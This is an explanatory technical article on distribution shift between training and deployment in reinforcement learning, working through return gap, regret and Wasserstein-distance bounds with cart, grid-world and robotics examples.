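# Distribution Shift Between Training and Deployment in Reinforcement Learning, and the Wasserstein Bounds on the Resulting Loss

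## What changes between training and deployment, and what counts as loss

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It takes actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers usually train the agent in one environment and deploy it in another. A walking robot, for example, learns in a physics simulator, where a fall does no damage, and then has to walk on real floors. The two environments never match exactly. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift, because the probabilities of what happens next differ from those in training. Roboticists also call it the "reality gap" or "sim-to-real gap".

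Theoretical results show that if the environment and the agent's expected rewards vary smoothly from one situation to the next, the loss from a shift is at most a constant times the shift's size, measured by the 1-Wasserstein distance (roughly, how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other). Whether this bound is useful depends on which part of the environment changed and which loss is bounded. Papers use similar terms but differ in which loss they bound.

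### The Markov decision process

Theorists describe the environment as a Markov decision process. Take a cart on a straight track with a mark at position 0. The *state* s is the cart's position in metres. At each step the agent chooses an *action* a, a push to the right (positive) or to the left (negative), and the cart moves to

s′ = 0.8s + a.

If the agent does nothing, the cart closes a fifth of its distance to the mark at every step. The *reward* at each step is 1 − |s|, which is 1 when the cart is on the mark and falls with distance from it.

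The *transition kernel*, p(s′ | s, a), gives a probability distribution over next states s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. The cart's kernel puts all the probability on a single next state. "Markov" means that the distribution over next states depends only on the present state and action. The *initial-state distribution* p0 is the distribution from which an episode's first state is drawn, and in training the cart always begins on the mark. A *policy* π is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random.

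An episode lasts H steps, where H is the *horizon*, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards. The idle policy always chooses a = 0. In training, with a horizon of 10, the cart starts on the mark, stays there and earns a return of 10.

The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from following a policy from state s onwards. For the idle cart with ten steps to go, V(0) = 10 and V(0.5) = 7.77, because from half a metre out the cart spends most of the episode moving slowly back. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation relates the two recursively, with Q at one step equal to the immediate reward plus the expected V at the next. For the idle cart, V(0.5) with ten steps left is 0.5 plus V(0.4) with nine steps left. V* and Q* are the value functions of the optimal policy.

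Some authors let the process run forever instead of fixing a horizon, and multiply the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 at every step then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9, so a discount factor behaves much like a horizon of that length. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) uses the episodic version. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning from Data, and Sample Complexity* (Zhou, Song and Yüksel, 2024) uses the discounted version and minimises costs instead of maximising rewards.

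### A different start and different dynamics

Qian and colleagues mark deployment quantities with a dagger, so p0† is the initial-state distribution at deployment and p† is the kernel. Either can differ from its training counterpart while the other stays the same.

Suppose first that only the start changes, and the cart begins at 0.5. Suppose alternatively that it begins on the mark as before, but the track now tilts a little, so that

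s′ = 0.8s + a + 0.1.

The idle policy is the same in all three rows below. The states it passes through are not.

| Environment | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Return over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Changed start | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.256 | 0.205 | 0.067 | 7.77 |
| Changed kernel | 0 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.244 | 0.295 | 0.433 | 7.23 |

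The two losses are similar in size but arise differently. Changing the start leaves the value function as it was, but the policy begins from a worse state, and 7.77 is the V(0.5) already computed. Changing the kernel changes the value function at every state, including those where the policy did well. The cart now heads for 0.5, the only position that the new rule maps to itself, instead of the mark.

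The same holds when states are random. Qian and colleagues write D_h for the distribution over states that a policy induces at step h. Drawing a state from D_h, an action from the policy and the next state from the kernel gives the distribution at step h+1. A change in p0 shifts the distribution once, at the start, and later steps carry that shift forward, while a change in p introduces a new shift at every step, adding to what has already accumulated.

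A policy learned from data may also encounter states it never saw in training. An agent that trained by idling on the mark would have no experience of position 0.4, but in the tilted environment it would soon be operating near there. If the policy is a neural network, its behavior in such unfamiliar states depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

### Where these two shifts sit among the others

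Starts and kernels are not the only things that can change. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort the possibilities by splitting one step of interaction into the mechanisms that generate it. The environment is in a state s, the agent receives an observation o of that state, an action a follows, then a next state s′, then a reward r. The joint probability of all five factorises as

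p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′),

and each factor can shift by itself. That gives five sources: the initial-state distribution, the observation mechanism, the implementation of the policy (someone compresses the network to run on cheaper hardware, say, and its choices alter), the transition dynamics, and the reward mechanism. A camera that sits at a new angle changes the observations, and a new price for energy may change the reward; the basic Wasserstein bounds hold both of these fixed and deal with the first and fourth sources only.

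The taxonomy also records whether the change happens between training and evaluation, during interaction while the agent is still learning, or both. Wibowo and colleagues call the first case the out-of-distribution regime. It includes the classic deployment problem, in which a finished policy is used in a new environment.

Wibowo and colleagues insist that a change in the visited states is a consequence of other changes rather than a sixth source of shift. It can result from a shift elsewhere or from the agent's own learning, which can lead it to new states even when the environment has not changed. Someone monitoring a deployed system therefore cannot tell from unfamiliar states in the log alone whether the cause is the starting states, the dynamics or the policy. They leave that diagnosis as an open problem.

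Whether a shift counts as a change in the initial state or in the dynamics depends on what the state includes. Wibowo and colleagues count the weather and the road layout in a driving simulator as part of the initial state, because the simulator fixes them when the episode begins. They count a change in a robot's mass as a change in dynamics. One could also include the mass in the state as a quantity that stays constant within an episode, and a heavier robot would then be an unusual initial state. The physics is the same either way, but a bound with separate terms for p0 and p will count the shift under a different term.

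Neither shift is reliably more harmful than the other. In a grid-world experiment, Wibowo and colleagues either moved the agent's starting side or set the obstacles moving, then scored how well three standard learning algorithms handled the change, from 0 to 1. DQN scored 0.449 after the changed start and 0.837 after the changed dynamics. PPO scored 0.569 and 0.386, and A2C scored 0.716 and 0.446, so both did worse after the changed dynamics. These agents kept learning after the change, which a frozen policy cannot do, and the five runs behind each score varied widely, so the scores are a poor guide to the size of the effect in deployment. They are still evidence against ranking the two shifts without considering the learning algorithm.

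### Three quantities that go by the name of loss

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) distinguishes the reality gap from the performance gap, since the phrase "sim-to-real gap" is often used for both. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and real environments. The performance gap is the difference in one policy's results between them, and it can be small even when the reality gap is large, provided the policy tolerates the difference. "Results" could still mean any of three quantities.

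The *return gap* is a policy's expected return in training minus its expected return in deployment. This is the performance gap just mentioned, which *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) calls the sim-to-real gap. *Deployment regret* is the expected return of the best policy for deployment minus that of the policy in use, both measured in deployment. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) reserves "sim-to-real gap" for deployment regret, and Zhou and colleagues call it the "robustness error". The *regret gap* is deployment regret minus the policy's regret in training, where it is compared with the best policy for training.

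A delivery robot with a single decision shows how much these can differ. It takes either the corridor or the ramp and earns a reward of 1 if it arrives, so its expected return is its probability of arriving. In training, that probability is 0.8 by the corridor and 0.5 by the ramp. At one deployment site, wet floors lower these probabilities to 0.4 and 0.1. At another site, the corridor probability is still 0.8, but the ramp has a better surface and the robot always arrives that way.

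| Policy and site | Return in training | Return in deployment | Return gap | Deployment regret | Regret gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, wet floors | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor, better ramp | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ramp, wet floors | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

In the first row, the policy's return halves because the wet floor makes the whole task harder, but the policy is still optimal. In the second row, the policy's return stays the same, but the policy now misses a fifth of the deliveries it could have made. In the third row, the policy is as poor a choice in deployment as it was in training.

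An identity connects the columns:

regret gap = return gap + (best return in deployment − best return in training).

On the wet floors the best return falls by 0.4, which cancels the return gap of 0.4. A policy that was optimal in training has zero regret in training, so the left-hand side is the deployment regret. Zhou and colleagues start from this split, in terms of costs and for the worst starting state, but they add the absolute values of the two parts. For the corridor on wet floors, that would give an upper bound of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, although the actual regret is zero. Treating the parts separately makes them easier to bound but loses any cancellation between them.

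Regret also depends on the actions available to the agent. Under the tilt, the cart's idle policy has a return gap of 10 − 7.23 = 2.77. If the motor can push left, an action of −0.1 at each step holds the cart on the mark, so the best return is 10 and the idle policy's regret is also 2.77. If the motor can only push right, no policy does better than idling, so the regret is zero, even though the kernels and the return gap are unchanged.

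Qian and colleagues derive the regret gap differently. At each state the policy visits in deployment, they subtract Q*† for the action it took from Q*† for the best action, and they sum these differences over the episode. Each difference is how much the action lowers the best total return still achievable, so the sum telescopes to the best return minus the policy's own, which is the deployment regret. They compute a matching quantity from the training episodes and call the absolute difference between the two the "rational risk gap". This is the regret gap, except that the training quantity is computed from a finite sample of episodes.

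Which of the three matters depends on the decision. An operator who has promised a certain delivery rate needs the return gap. Someone deciding whether to pay for retraining needs the regret, because retraining can't recover the loss that even the best policy would incur on a wet floor.

### Documented failures after a change in dynamics

Recent robotics work has measured the effects of such shifts, although it generally reports success rates, which only roughly approximate return. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a walking policy for a two-legged robot that weighs about 19 kg and has point feet. They used domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physical parameters at random during training so that the policy learns to handle a range of them. The payload varied from −1 to 3 kg and the friction coefficient from 0.4 to 1.2. They then tested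 the policy in a second simulator. With a 15 kg load, the robot completed 3.33% of its ten-second walking segments, collapsing backwards shortly after the start. Without that load but with a friction coefficient of 0.25, it completed 53.67%. The physical robot failed every trial under the heavy load and every trial on an oiled surface.

Those figures alone could mean either that the policy was at fault or that the task had become impossible. Dai and colleagues ruled out the second explanation by adapting the policy with about 30 minutes of data from each new condition. In simulation, the adapted policy completed 97.33% of segments under load and 98.67% on slippery ground. On the real robot, it succeeded in 80% and 100% of trials, respectively, with five trials per condition. Measured in success rate, the original policy's regret in simulation was therefore at least 94 percentage points under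 load and 45 on slippery ground.

A policy trained on a wider range, with payloads up to 20 kg and friction down to 0.05, scored 0% in both conditions even though the range included them. It had learned to shuffle along on its knees, which kept it stable. Dai and colleagues counted this as failure because the task was to walk upright, so the score reflects their criterion as much as the physics.

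In *Estimate, Don't Imitate*, Shcherba, Abel and colleagues (2026) describe a milder case, in which a robot arm pushed a cube to a target position and angle. The policy succeeded in 99.2% of 1,000 simulated episodes and in 19 of 25 real ones, or 76%. Its successes took 78 control steps on average in the real episodes, against 26 in simulation. Shcherba and colleagues identify mismatched dynamics as the main difference. The same pushes turned the real cube too far or not far enough, which hurt most when the policy tried to pivot it on a corner. This explanation is based on watching the episodes, and the policy was also using real camera images for the first time, so some of the drop may come from the observation mechanism. The return gap is about 23 percentage points. The regret is unknown because nobody trained a policy for the real cube, but it is at most 24 points because the success rate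 cannot exceed 100%.

A large return gap can also have little effect on which policy is best to choose. *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a benchmark for an inexpensive robot arm, compares several policies in simulation and on the real arm, including the vision-language-action models GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. All of them did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. GR00T put a single object in a bin in 9 of 9 simulated episodes but only 3 of 9 real ones. The paper attributes the low real-world scores on the bin tasks largely to a change in dynamics, because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and slid away when the arm touched it. It still concludes that comparisons between policies carry over from simulation to the real arm. If so, the policy with the best simulated score will succeed less often on the real arm but will still be about the best choice among the candidates.

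## How the 1-Wasserstein distance measures a change in dynamics

A heavy load on a walking robot and a tilt in the cart's track both change the transition kernel, but kilograms and degrees of slope have no common scale. A bound on lost return requires a single number that measures either change by its effect on the next state. The 1-Wasserstein distance, W1, provides this number by comparing two probability distributions over states. It is defined using a *metric* d(x, y), which gives the distance between any two states. For the cart, d is the distance along the track in metres.

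### Moving probability from one distribution to the other

Think of each distribution as a pile of sand with a total weight of 1. Turning the training pile μ into the deployment pile ν means moving sand, and moving a weight w over a distance d costs w × d. A *coupling* is a complete plan for the move. Formally, it is a joint distribution Γ(x, y), the amount that goes from x to y, in which everything leaving x adds up to μ(x) and everything arriving at y adds up to ν(y). W1 is the cost of the cheapest plan:

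W1(μ, ν) = min over couplings Γ of Σ Γ(x, y) · d(x, y).

With continuous states, an integral replaces the sum. Because the total weight is 1, the result is also the average distance moved, so W1 for the cart is in metres.

Suppose the cart stands on the mark and a jolt throws it left or right with equal probability, by 0.3 m in training and by 0.5 m in deployment. Then μ has half its probability at −0.3 and half at 0.3, while ν has half at −0.5 and half at 0.5. Let t be the amount of probability that the plan moves from −0.3 to −0.5. Since the total at each point must be one half, t determines the other three amounts in the plan.

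| From | To −0.5 | To 0.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | t, over 0.2 m | 0.5 − t, over 0.8 m | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 − t, over 0.8 m | t, over 0.2 m | 0.5 |

Under this plan, the sand moves an average distance of 2t × 0.2 + 2(0.5 − t) × 0.8 = 0.8 − 1.2t metres. Splitting each half evenly between the two destinations gives t = 0.25 and an average of 0.5 m. The average is smallest at the largest possible t, 0.5, where all the sand stays on its own side and moves 0.2 m. So W1 is 0.2 m.

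### The same distance as a difference in expectation

Return is an expected value, so a bound on it needs a link between moving probability and changing an expectation. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality provides the link. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function f is the largest ratio of |f(x) − f(y)| to d(x, y), in other words its steepest slope. The duality theorem states that

W1(μ, ν) = max of E_μ[f] − E_ν[f] over all functions f with Lipschitz constant at most 1,

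where E_μ[f] is the expected value of f when the state comes from μ. (Strictly, both definitions use an infimum and a supremum, in case no plan or function attains the extreme.)

The easier half of the theorem is an inequality. If x and y are drawn together from any coupling of μ and ν, then E_μ[f] − E_ν[f] is the expected value of f(x) − f(y). When f is 1-Lipschitz, this is at most the expected value of d(x, y), so no such function can give a difference larger than the expected distance under any coupling. The harder half is that the largest difference over all 1-Lipschitz functions equals the smallest expected distance over all couplings.

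We can use this to check W1 for the jolt. The function f(s) = s gives a difference of zero, since both distributions have mean zero. The function f(s) = −|s| has expected value −0.3 in training and −0.5 in deployment, a difference of 0.2. That equals the average distance moved in the plan above, so both the function and the plan are optimal, and W1 is 0.2. The cart's reward, 1 − |s|, is the same function plus 1, so its expected value after the jolt is 0.7 in training and 0.5 in deployment, a drop of exactly W1.

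For a steeper function with Lipschitz constant L, dividing by L brings it back into the allowed class, which gives

|E_μ[f] − E_ν[f]| ≤ L · W1(μ, ν).

The Wasserstein bounds on lost return use this inequality with a value function in place of f. The dual form is also popular elsewhere in machine learning. According to the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026), one main reason is that a neural network can represent f, so the programmer trains a network instead of searching over couplings.

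### From two distributions to two kernels

The initial-state distributions can go straight into W1. If the cart starts on the mark in training and at 0.5 in deployment, W1(p0†, p0) is 0.5. A kernel is harder, because it contains a separate next-state distribution for every state and action. The usual solution is to compute W1 for each state and action and keep the largest value:

ε = sup over s and a of W1(p†(· | s, a), p(· | s, a)).

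This is the *kernel distance*, which Qian and colleagues use to measure the shift in dynamics. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) apply the same quantity to a learned model of the environment, and call the model Δ-accurate if the distance never exceeds Δ. On the tilted track, the next position differs by 0.1 for every cart position and push, so ε is 0.1.

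Unlike a tilt, most changes in dynamics shift the next position by different amounts in different states. Suppose the deployed cart closes 30% of its distance to the mark at each step instead of 20%, so that s′ = 0.7s + a. The two next positions then differ by 0.1|s|. On a track that reaches 5 m to either side, the kernel distance is 0.5, five times that of the tilt, and on an endless track it is infinite. But an idle cart that starts on the mark stays there in both environments, so its return is still 10, while the tilt reduced it by 2.77. From any other start, the idle cart does better in deployment because it gets back to the mark faster.

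A large ε can come from states that the policy never visits, and ε doesn't distinguish a helpful change from a harmful one, because W1 is the same for both. The worst-case function can also differ from one state to the next. Zhou and colleagues show this by taking the two suprema in the opposite order. For one function f, they find the largest difference in its expected next value over all states and actions, and then they maximise over all f with Lipschitz constant 1. The result is again ε. But an agent has a particular value function, which may be very different from the worst f. Zhou and colleagues therefore get tighter bounds from the discrepancy for a single function (the value-weighted discrepancy, when that function is a value function), but they keep ε because it is easier to interpret.

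Averaging over visited states and actions would remove some of this pessimism. Zhu and colleagues describe a training method, Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning, that limits such an average using squared 2-Wasserstein distances (W2, which squares the distances in the transport cost). However, the average depends on the policy, so a new policy that visits other states changes the measured size of the shift even though neither environment has changed.

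### Total variation and Kullback–Leibler divergence on the cart

Two other common measures do not require a metric. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions μ and ν assign to the same event. For discrete states, it equals half the sum of |μ(x) − ν(x)|. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is the expected logarithm of the ratio μ(x)/ν(x), with x drawn from μ. It depends on the order of the two distributions, and it is infinite if μ assigns positive probability to an event that has probability zero under ν.

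On the tilted track, a cart at 0 that does nothing stays at 0 in training and moves to 0.1 in deployment. The probability that the cart is at exactly 0 is 1 in training and 0 in deployment, so total variation is 1. The divergence is infinite in both directions. Both values would be the same whether the tilt moved the cart by a millimetre or by five metres, but W1 would be 0.001 in the first case and 5 in the second.

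Asadi and colleagues make this argument with a random jolt like the one above. If the environment adds or subtracts c1 and the model adds or subtracts c2, the divergence is infinite unless the two are equal, and total variation is 1 when the outcomes don't overlap, while W1 is |c1 − c2|. They consider this especially important in high-dimensional spaces, where the states that occur usually lie on a thin surface, and two such surfaces can easily fail to overlap even when they are close together.

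The cart without noise is an extreme case, though. If both environments add the same Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to the next position, all three measures are finite.

| Noise σ (m) | W1 (m) | Total variation | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9999994 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.383 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.005 |

W1 stays at 0.1 at any noise level because the optimal transport plan always moves all the probability mass 0.1 m to the right. The other two measures fall as the noise grows because they depend on how easily an observer could distinguish the environments by where the cart lands. With a metre of noise, an observer could hardly tell from a single landing which environment the cart was in.

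Total variation can also be the more useful measure. For any function f it satisfies

|E_μ[f] − E_ν[f]| ≤ (max f − min f) × total variation,

with no requirement that f be smooth. Suppose a task pays 1 only when the cart is exactly on the mark and 0 everywhere else. A shift of one millimetre then loses the whole reward. Total variation of 1 correctly allows for that, while W1 of 0.001 is no help, because this reward has a jump and so no finite Lipschitz constant. The ranking of shifts can differ as well. If the cart had a 1% chance of being thrown 30 m off, total variation would be only 0.01 but W1 would be 0.3, three times that of the tilt.

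Zhu and colleagues also advise against using transport distances everywhere, because they find that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is often informative enough, and easier to compute, when two distributions already overlap well. W1 has its clearest advantage when the physics is nearly deterministic or the kernel is learned from data. A model built directly from recorded transitions puts its probability on finitely many points, so its total variation distance from a continuous kernel is 1 however much data there is, while W1 can shrink towards zero. This is one of the main reasons Zhou and colleagues use W1.

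### Random actions in Cliff Walking

Qian and colleagues run some of their experiments on Cliff Walking, a game on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The rows are numbered 0 to 3 from the top and the columns 0 to 11 from the left. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, (3, 0), and has to reach the bottom-right corner, (3, 11). The ten cells between them are a cliff. Under the standard rules, the agent loses 100 points and returns to the start if it falls, and loses 1 point for any other step.

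During training, but not in deployment, the environment replaces a fraction ρ of the agent's actions with one of the four moves, drawn uniformly. Since the random draw can pick the agent's chosen move, that move happens in training with probability 1 − ρ + ρ/4 = 1 − 0.75ρ, and each of the other three with probability ρ/4.

The metric here is Manhattan distance, the number of rows plus the number of columns between two cells, which Asadi and colleagues also use for a grid of their own. Deployment puts all the probability on one cell, so the only possible plan is to move there all the probability that landed elsewhere in training. W1 is therefore ρ/4 times the sum of the three distances.

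The table gives these distances for an open interior cell, (1, 5), and for the cell above the cliff's last column, (2, 10). The four middle columns show how far each move's outcome lies from the intended next cell.

| Cell and action | Intended next cell | Up | Right | Down | Left | Sum | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5), right | (1, 6) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.5ρ |
| (2, 10), right | (2, 11) | 2 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 16 | 4ρ |
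| (2, 10), down | (3, 0), after a fall | 12 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 34 | 8.5ρ |

In the open, any two different neighbours of a cell are 2 apart, so the direction of the action makes no difference. At (2, 10), an accidental move down sends the agent to the start, which is one row and eleven columns from the cell that "right" would have reached. If the agent chooses "down", the start is the intended next cell, and the three other outcomes are all far from it.

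Total variation is 0.75ρ in every row, since that is the probability of landing somewhere other than the intended cell. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is also the same in every row. It is −ln(1 − 0.75ρ) with the deployment distribution first, or 0.078 when ρ is 0.1, and infinite with the training distribution first, because training allows moves that never happen in deployment.

The largest W1 for any action in a cell where the agent can stand is 8.5ρ, which occurs for "down" above the last cliff column. For "down" above the cliff in column c, the three distances are c + 2, c + 2 and c, which add up to 3c + 4, so the sum is largest in the last cliff column. ε is therefore 0.85 cells at the 10% randomisation that Qian and colleagues use to compare training techniques, and 5.95 cells at their highest setting, 70%.

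But this maximum occurs when the agent deliberately steps off the cliff. The shortest safe route goes up one cell, along the edge and down to the goal in 13 steps. Its largest W1 is 4ρ, and the 13 values add up to 32ρ, an average of about 2.5ρ. On a longer route along the top row, W1 never exceeds 1.25ρ. The kernel distance is 8.5ρ whichever of these routes the agent takes. The training environment is also safer than the deployment environment at the step that sets this distance, because a random action sometimes keeps the agent from falling.

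These figures assume that a fall returns the agent to the start. Qian and colleagues write that frequent falls early in training trigger the terminal condition very quickly, which suggests that a fall may end the episode in their version. The agent would then have no obvious position on the grid after a fall. If we leave it in the cliff cell where it landed, an accidental "down" at (2, 10) puts it only 2 cells from (2, 11), and all three rows of the table become 1.5ρ.

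The table also leaves out the 100-point penalty, because W1 between next-state distributions depends only on where the agent lands, not on the reward it receives. At (2, 10), accidental falls make the expected immediate reward for "right" 99 × ρ/4 = 24.75ρ lower in training than in deployment. A bound that assumes the expected reward for a state and action is the same in training and deployment would need an extra term for this difference.

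### Changing the metric changes the ranking

The W1 values in the table depend on the choice of Manhattan distance. If every two different states were at distance 1 instead, it would not matter where probability moved, so W1 would equal total variation and the three rows would tie. Zhu and colleagues call the transport cost function, which sets the cost of moving from one point to another, the main modelling decision in applications of this kind. They recommend distances based on the physics or the goal of the task when available.

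On the grid, a natural way to measure the distance from one cell to another is to count the moves between them. Manhattan distance ignores the cliff, so it puts the start and goal 11 apart although the walk takes 13 moves. However, the number of moves can depend on direction. The agent can get from (2, 11) back to the start in two moves, by stepping left and then off the cliff, but getting from the start to (2, 11) takes twelve. A distance that differs by direction is a *quasimetric* rather than a metric. The definition by couplings still works with it, but W1 from training to deployment may then differ from W1 in the opposite direction.

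Mixed units are a more common problem. If the cart carries a hinged pole, the state consists of a position in metres and an angle in radians. When the distance between states is the sum of the two differences, a change in dynamics that moves the next position by 0.10 m counts as twice as large as one that moves the next angle by 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees.

| Units in the metric | W1, position shift | W1, angle shift |
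|---|---|---|
| Metres and radians | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Metres and degrees | 0.10 | 2.86 |
| Centimetres and degrees | 10 | 2.86 |
| Share of the allowed range (2.4 m and 0.21 radians) | 0.042 | 0.238 |

The physics is the same in every row, but the position shift is larger than the angle shift in the first and third rows and smaller in the others. Zhu and colleagues advise normalising mixed units so that no single coordinate dominates. The last row does this by dividing each coordinate by its allowed range, but that choice assumes that a pole about to fall is as serious as a cart about to leave the track.

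The Lipschitz constant cancels part of this arbitrariness. Doubling every distance doubles W1 and halves L, so the bound L · W1 stays the same. But rescaling a single coordinate can change the bound. Suppose the value function drops by 1 for each metre from the mark and by 20 for each radian of lean. In metres and radians, L is 20, so the bound on the change in expected value is 20 × 0.10 = 2 for the position shift, although that shift can change the value by at most 0.1. If the metric counts each radian as 20 m, L is 1, and the bounds are 0.1 for the position shift and 1 for the angle shift, both as tight as possible. The bound is tighter when the metric's distances match differences in value more closely, but knowing those differences in advance requires already knowing much of the value function.

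### Distances between images

Many agents receive camera images instead of positions and angles. If an engineer treats the image as the state, W1 needs a distance between images. The obvious choice, Euclidean distance between pixel values, can count slightly weaker light as a bigger change than an object moving across the image. Suppose a white image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, contains a black object of 5 by 5 pixels. Moving the object to a place where it doesn't overlap its old position changes 50 pixels by 1 each, so the distance is √50, or about 7.1, whether the object moved by 5 pixels or by 90. Dimming the whole image by 0.1 changes nearly 10,000 pixels and gives a distance of about 10.

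Zhu and colleagues conclude that raw observations are rarely the right space for transport, partly because estimates of Wasserstein distances from samples can converge slowly in high dimensions. The usual alternative is to pass each image through a neural network, called an *encoder*, and measure the distance between the resulting lists of features. The meaning of that distance depends on how the encoder was trained. In one method they describe, the squared distance between the features of two states estimates the average length of the path from one to the other. Such features are much closer to what an agent needs than pixels are, because two places that look similar can be a long path apart if a wall stands between them.

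A distance between learned features can reflect the encoder as well as the dynamics. Zhu and colleagues warn that performance may degrade when the distribution of features shifts, even if the encoder stays frozen. An encoder trained only on simulated images may respond unpredictably to real ones, so a large distance could come from the encoder and not from the dynamics. A small distance can also mislead. WAPPO, another method in the survey, trains the encoder to make W1 between the features of two visual domains small. That can help a policy transfer, but the small distance is then partly a result of the training objective, so it is weak evidence that the environments were alike to begin with.

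The measure used to compare features must also be a metric, because the dual formula with Lipschitz functions requires one. Some applications use cosine dissimilarity, which depends only on the angle between two lists of numbers. It isn't a metric: the dissimilarity between two directions 90 degrees apart is 1, but the two 45-degree steps between them add up to only 0.59. Zhu and colleagues therefore use the name "Wasserstein distance" only when the dissimilarity comes from a metric. Even with a metric, the bound fails if the encoder discards something that affects the return. Suppose it gives identical features to a full and an empty battery. A shift that drains the battery faster then has a W1 of zero in feature space, and since the value differs between two states at distance zero, no finite L can make the bound hold.

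## From a one-step error in the dynamics to lost return

The kernel distance ε limits how far the deployment environment can displace the next state in one step, but that displacement can lower the reward at every later step. The standard way to bound the total loss is to split the return gap into one term per transition, apply the duality inequality to each term, and add the results. The policy and the reward function stay fixed throughout, so only p0 and p change.

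### Changing one transition at a time

Let J be a policy's expected return in training, J† its expected return in deployment, and V_h its training value function from step h onwards. Let J_k be the expected return of an episode that begins in the deployment environment and switches to the training environment after k transitions. If k is 0, only the starting state comes from deployment, so J_0 is the expected value of V_1 under p0†. An episode of H steps contains H − 1 transitions, so J_{H−1} is J†.

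Compare an episode that switches after k − 1 transitions with one that switches after k. The two are alike up to step k, where the first draws its next state from p and the second from p†. From there on both run in training, so the expected remaining return is V_{k+1} at the state where the agent lands. J_{k−1} − J_k is therefore the average of

E_p[V_{k+1}] − E_{p†}[V_{k+1}]

over the states that the policy reaches at step k in deployment and the actions it takes there. Adding these differences for every k, together with the effect of the changed start, gives

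J − J† = (E_{p0}[V_1] − E_{p0†}[V_1]) + Σ_{k=1}^{H−1} E†_k[ E_p[V_{k+1}] − E_{p†}[V_{k+1}] ],

where E†_k is the average over deployment states and actions at step k.

This identity is exact and doesn't assume smoothness. On the tilted track, where each step ends 0.1 m further right, it splits the idle policy's loss of 2.77 over nine transitions. The slope in the table is the slope of the training value function for the steps that remain after the transition.

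| Transition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of V_{k+1} | 4.33 | 4.16 | 3.95 | 3.69 | 3.36 | 2.95 | 2.44 | 1.80 | 1.00 | |
| Loss | 0.433 | 0.416 | 0.395 | 0.369 | 0.336 | 0.295 | 0.244 | 0.180 | 0.100 | 2.77 |

The first displacement reduces the return by more than four times as much as the last, because the cart spends the rest of the episode recovering from it.

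The identity combines training values with deployment states. If the mixed episodes start with the training dynamics instead, they give a version with deployment values and training states. An engineer can't evaluate either version before deployment, because one requires deployment states and the other deployment values. The bound avoids this problem by taking the worst case over states.

### Bounding each term

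Let L_V be the largest Lipschitz constant among V_1, …, V_H. By duality, the first bracket in the identity is at most L_V · W1(p0†, p0), and each of the H − 1 terms in the sum is at most L_V · ε, whatever states the policy visits. So

|J − J†| ≤ L_V · W1(p0†, p0) + (H − 1) · L_V · ε.

For the idle cart with ten steps to go, L_V is 4.46. If only the starting position changes, by 0.5 m, the bound is 2.23, equal to the loss. For the tilt, the bound is 9 × 4.46 × 0.1 = 4.02, while the loss is 2.77. The bound is larger than the loss only because it uses the steepest value function at every step. With the slopes in the table, it would be exact here too.

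With discounting and no fixed horizon, the value function is the same at every step, and the displacement at transition t carries a weight of γ^t. The weights γ + γ² + γ³ + … add up to γ/(1 − γ), so

|J − J†| ≤ L_V · W1(p0†, p0) + γ · L_V · ε/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.95 the kernel term is 19 times L_V · ε.

### Where L_V comes from

L_V depends on the value function, which is usually unknown, so a useful bound requires deriving L_V from two simpler quantities. The first is L_r, the Lipschitz constant of the expected reward as a function of the state when the policy chooses the action. The second is the *closed-loop Lipschitz constant* K, the largest factor by which one step under the policy can multiply the W1 distance between two state distributions. For the idle cart, K is 0.8, since two carts 1 m apart are 0.8 m apart one step later.

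Start the same policy from two states at distance d. After t steps the two state distributions are at most K^t · d apart, so the expected rewards at that step differ by at most L_r · K^t · d. Discounting and summing gives a geometric series:

L_V ≤ L_r · (1 + γK + (γK)² + …) = L_r/(1 − γK).

The series converges only if γK is below 1. With γ = 0.95, K must stay below about 1.053, so the formula still applies when the dynamics push states apart a little, as long as discounting shrinks the later differences faster than they grow.

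K depends on both the policy and the physics. Suppose the motor can push in both directions without a reward penalty, and the policy is a = −0.8s, which returns the cart to the mark in one step from any position. Two carts under this policy meet after one step, so K is 0 and L_V is 1. In training, where the cart starts on the mark, this policy and the idle policy earn identical returns, but the idle policy's bound for the tilt is more than four times as large.

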